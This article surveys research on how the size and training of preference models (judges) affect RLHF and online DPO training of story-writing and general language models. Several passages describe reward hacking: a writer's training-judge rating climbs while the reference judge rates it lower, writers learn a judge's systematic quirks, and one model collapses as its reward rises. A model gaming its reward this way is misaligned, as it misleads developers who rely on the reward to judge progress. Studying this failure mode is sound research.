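A preference model chooses between existing responses on a fixed test, but during training the language model's responses keep changing and can soon look unlike any in the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical survey, points out that accuracy on the original kind of response therefore doesn't guarantee good results on the new kind. The preference model's size might matter either more or less in training than fixed tests suggest.

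Raychev and colleagues built generative preference models, or judges, of several sizes and measured how well each one trained a language model to write stories.

### From story votes to trained writers

A 32B Qwen3 model was trained on 21,000 story pairs from LitBench, which uses Reddit votes as labels. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. This reference judge then relabelled about 22,000 pairs of Reddit stories, and judges with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters were trained on its labels.

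Those judges then trained writers, language models with 0.6B to 8B parameters, by online direct preference optimisation (online DPO). At each step, the writer produces two stories for the same prompt and the judge picks one. The update makes the picked story more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the writer from before training.

Every ten training steps, the researchers sampled new stories from each writer. The reference judge compared stories from different writers and different stages of training, and the researchers used its choices to give each version an Elo rating. A 100-point lead means the judge should prefer that version's story about 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead raises that to about 91%.

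### Accurate judges that trained weaker writers

Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference judge more often on the fixed test than judges that answered directly, at every size. Yet the direct-answer judges trained the higher-rated writer in seven of eight matched settings, and their writers' best ratings were 126 points higher on average. The exception was a 0.6B writer with a 4B judge, where the writer trained by the reasoning judge was rated higher, 1,048 to 1,013. When Raychev and colleagues resampled the comparisons, the direct-answer lead was clearly above zero in five of the eight settings.

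A 4B reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier, less accurate version trained the stronger writer.

These results don't show that reasoning itself does harm, because the gap could also come from how the judges were trained. The direct-answer judges learned by imitating the reference labels, while the reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct verdict regardless of the reasoning behind it.

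### What a larger judge added

These were the highest-rated combinations:

| Writer | Judge | Best Elo rating | Average of five best ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B, direct answer | 1736 | 1645 |
| 4B | 14B, direct answer | 1719 | 1630 |
| 4B | 8B, direct answer | 1549 | 1513 |
| 4B | 8B, reasoning | 1507 | 1488 |
| 4B | 4B, direct answer | 1488 | 1467 |
| 4B | 14B, reasoning | 1451 | 1437 |

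Larger direct-answer judges trained better 4B writers, even when the judge was much larger than the writer. Replacing the 4B judge with the 14B one raised the writer's best rating by 231 points, which means the reference judge would prefer its stories to those of the writer trained with the 4B judge about 79% of the time. The gains from larger reasoning judges were less steady, and the 14B one trained a slightly weaker writer than the 8B one did.

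Raychev and colleagues fitted a line to the five-best averages from all 16 runs. For direct-answer judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the writer's size with a gain of 176. For reasoning judges, the gains were 116 and 119. The fit accounts for 95% of the variation, but a close fit is unsurprising with six coefficients and only 16 results. The fit also averages over uneven steps; between the 4B and 14B direct-answer judges, for example, the observed gain was only about 90 points per doubling.

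Training the judge on story preferences also made a large difference. In a separate set of ratings, a 4B writer peaked at 961 with a trained 4B direct-answer judge and at 476 with the same judge before that training.

### A falling writer with a rising score

One 4B writer, trained by a 4B reasoning judge, reached a rating of 803 from the reference judge after 320 steps, then fell to 501 by step 460. This drop means the reference judge would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. Over the same 140 steps, the writer's rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, so a developer who watched only that rating would have thought the writer was still improving.

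Individual ratings are noisy. This writer was rated 577 only ten steps before the end, so the exact size of its fall is unreliable. But across the eight matched settings, writers with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their best and final ratings, compared with 60 for writers with direct-answer judges. Larger writers also peaked sooner under a 4B reasoning judge. The 8B writer peaked at around step 130, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end.

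The DPO loss helps explain how an accurate judge can train a writer badly. For each pair, it is

loss = −log sigmoid(β × Δ),

where Δ measures how far training has shifted the writer towards the picked story and away from the other, and β controls how tightly the loss holds the writer to its starting point. If the judge picks the worse story, the update pushes the writer in the wrong direction. The damage depends on which pair it was. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but a judge that makes the same mistake whenever a story uses a certain trick will teach the writer that trick. Test accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally.

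*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that account for how much each error harms training. These measures usually predict the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

Even correct verdicts can train a language model to write worse. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The judge correctly picks a sympathetic response over a clinical one, but justifies the choice by saying that the sympathetic response's bulleted list is easier to scan. A fixed test gives full credit for that verdict, but a language model trained on many such verdicts could learn to add bullets instead of sympathy.

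Lai and colleagues trained the same 8B language model with each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three fixed tests. The language model kept improving with the 14B judge, but with the 32B judge its benchmark scores collapsed even as its reward rose. On PPE-Human, 62.4% of the 32B judge's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 36.9% for the 14B judge. The two judges differ in training as well as size, so the collapse isn't evidence against large judges in general.

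Accuracy may predict training results better than this case suggests. Lai and colleagues report correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between a judge's accuracy and the average benchmark score of the model it trained, but the collapsed run probably lowers those correlations a lot. Across the six other runs they list, accuracy on PPE-Human correlates at 0.65 with the final average. A stricter score, which also requires sound reasons, correlates at 0.92, though six runs are too few to measure either correlation precisely.

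### What the reference judge can't establish

No person rated the stories in the experiment by Raychev and colleagues. The reference judge supplied the labels for the smaller judges and then graded the writers trained with those judges. A larger judge may be just a better copy of the reference judge, quirks included. If so, its writer would get higher ratings without writing stories that people like more.

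The stories give some reason for concern. The highest-rated version of a 4B writer trained by a 4B direct-answer judge opened 94% of its stories with the same line. The reference judge compares two stories at a time, so it can't penalise a writer for repeating itself across prompts.

Raychev and colleagues also had a different judge, the 235B version of Qwen3, compare stories from writers trained by direct-answer and reasoning judges. It preferred the direct-answer writer in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, plus or minus about 11 points). This result is inconclusive, and the new judge came from the same model family and also answered directly, so the reference judge's apparent preference for direct-answer training could still reflect a bias it shares with other direct-answer judges. The check compared only the two formats, so nobody has tested the benefit of judge size with another grader.

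The Elo ratings also make no adjustment for style, such as length or formatting. LitBench balances story lengths, so the reference judge is unlikely to have learned to favour longer stories. But this may not hold for a trained writer's stories, which can differ from those Reddit users write. The experiment therefore shows that larger judges train writers that the reference judge rates higher, but not that this advantage would remain after controlling for style.

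The results may also depend on β, which was 0.02 in all the size comparisons. In a separate test with a direct-answer judge, the writer's best rating rose from about 378 at a β of 0.1 to 1,122 at 0.002. Small and large judges may work best at different values, in which case using the same β for both could exaggerate or understate the effect of size.

### Training results with style control

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained scalar preference models from 7B to 72B and used each one to train the same 7B language model. The language model trained with the largest preference model got the best style-controlled score on Arena-Hard.

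The 7B preference model's result depended heavily on whether the score was style-controlled. The language model trained with it had improved mainly by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with the 72B preference model. This is what one would expect if larger preference models rely less on length and uncontrolled scores hide part of their advantage. Smaller preference models also gave noisier rewards, and training needed extra measures to stay stable.

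But many Arena-Hard prompts are technical, and a language model grades the responses. Training with the 72B preference model also raised accuracy on a mathematics competition test about three points more than training with the 7B one, so some of its advantage probably came from rewarding correct answers. Readers of poems or cover letters might not notice any difference.

The experiments by Lai and colleagues give a smaller size comparison, between 8B and 14B judges built on Qwen3. Each trained the same 8B language model, which they then tested on two general benchmarks, WildBench and the second version of Arena-Hard:

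| How the judge was trained | WildBench, 8B then 14B judge | Arena-Hard v2, 8B then 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4, then 83.7 | 46.6, then 51.0 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts | 84.3, then 88.1 | 53.1, then 55.9 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts with sound reasons | 89.2, then 92.6 | 59.5, then 60.2 |

The larger judge did better in every comparison, by 0.7 to 4.4 points. Training the 8B judge to give sound reasons helped more, adding 9.8 points on WildBench and 12.9 on Arena-Hard. An 8B judge with this training therefore beat a 14B judge with no preference training.

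Gains from size may also level off. In *RANGER* (2026), language models of three sizes judged how well an agent searched a graph for relevant information. Replacing an 8B judge with a 24B one improved the trained agent substantially, but moving to 128B added very little. The smallest judge gave the most generous rewards, which may have given the agent more judging errors to exploit. Searching a graph has little in common with writing a story, so size could stop helping at a quite different point when training writers.

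Wang and colleagues trained the language model QwQ-32B by reinforcement learning with each of two preference models, and it scored 73.5 on an in-house creative-writing benchmark with one and 78.1 with the other. Both preference models had 72 billion parameters and learned from the same in-house preference data, but the one that led to the higher score had first been trained on the WorldPM forum votes, so the comparison tests forum pre-training, not size. It suggests that forum votes can help train a writer, even though more of them didn't improve results on the subjective test sets. The gain was larger for code, from 56.6 to 64.5, and smaller for open-ended questions, from 70.3 to 71.4.

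In another set of WorldPM results, fine-tuned 7B preference models each chose the best of 64 responses from a 7B language model, while fine-tuned 72B preference models did the same with responses from a 72B language model. The chosen responses scored 65.9 to 74.6 on Arena-Hard at 7B and 88.5 to 90.8 at 72B. These results don't isolate the effect of preference model size, because the size of the language model changed too.

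### How far a preference model can be pushed

The more responses a preference model chooses from, the more likely it is to pick one it has overrated. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much real improvement the preference data can support before this happens.

Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70B preference model as the truth. They trained scalar models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each scalar model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt, and the 70B model scored the picks. For each amount of training data, the researchers recorded the largest gain at any number of responses.

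With M as the number of comparisons, the gain closely followed

gain = a + b × √(log M)

at all three sizes. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation at 0.6B, 98.9% at 1.7B and 97.2% at 4B. This is very slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain from a simplified model of the problem:

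gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

σ is how much the true quality of responses varies. K measures how far optimisation moves the language model from its original responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is much larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, and it may lower quality by exploiting errors.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, because the limit holds however well a model uses the comparisons. A larger preference model could still get closer to the limit. It might also generalize better across prompts, which p loosely represents. But p multiplies M inside the logarithm, so doubling p would help only as much as doubling the data.

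The close fits show that the curves for the three sizes have the same shape, but they don't show how far apart the curves are. The experiment also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a language model, and only about 7% of its training prompts were tagged as creative writing. It supports the idea that data limits what optimisation can achieve at every size tested, but it doesn't show how much a larger preference model improves a writer.

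### Letting readers compare the writers

None of these experiments had people compare stories by writers trained with small judges and writers trained with large ones. To test this, researchers could train four judges of different sizes from one model family on the same human votes, then use each judge to train copies of the same writer. They should choose β and the stopping point separately for each judge, using prompts that the readers won't see, and repeat each training run several times.

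Readers would then compare two stories written for the same prompt, one by a small judge's writer and one by a large judge's writer, without knowing which was which. A version of the style-control regression could separate the writers from their style:

P(reader picks the large judge's writer) = sigmoid(g + wZ).

Z is the style difference, w is its weight, and g is the advantage that remains when the two stories have the same style. If g is above zero, training with the large judge has improved the writer in ways that readers value beyond length and formatting. Researchers should also report the uncorrected result and check a subset of pairs with nearly equal lengths.

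With 1,000 independent comparisons, the share of wins has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a 55% to 45% preference would be distinguishable from an even split. If readers agreed with the reference judge used by Raychev and colleagues, doubling a direct-answer judge's size would produce a much larger preference, about 69% to 31%. Readers should also see several stories by each writer, because a reader who sees only one can't tell that most of the others begin with the same line.
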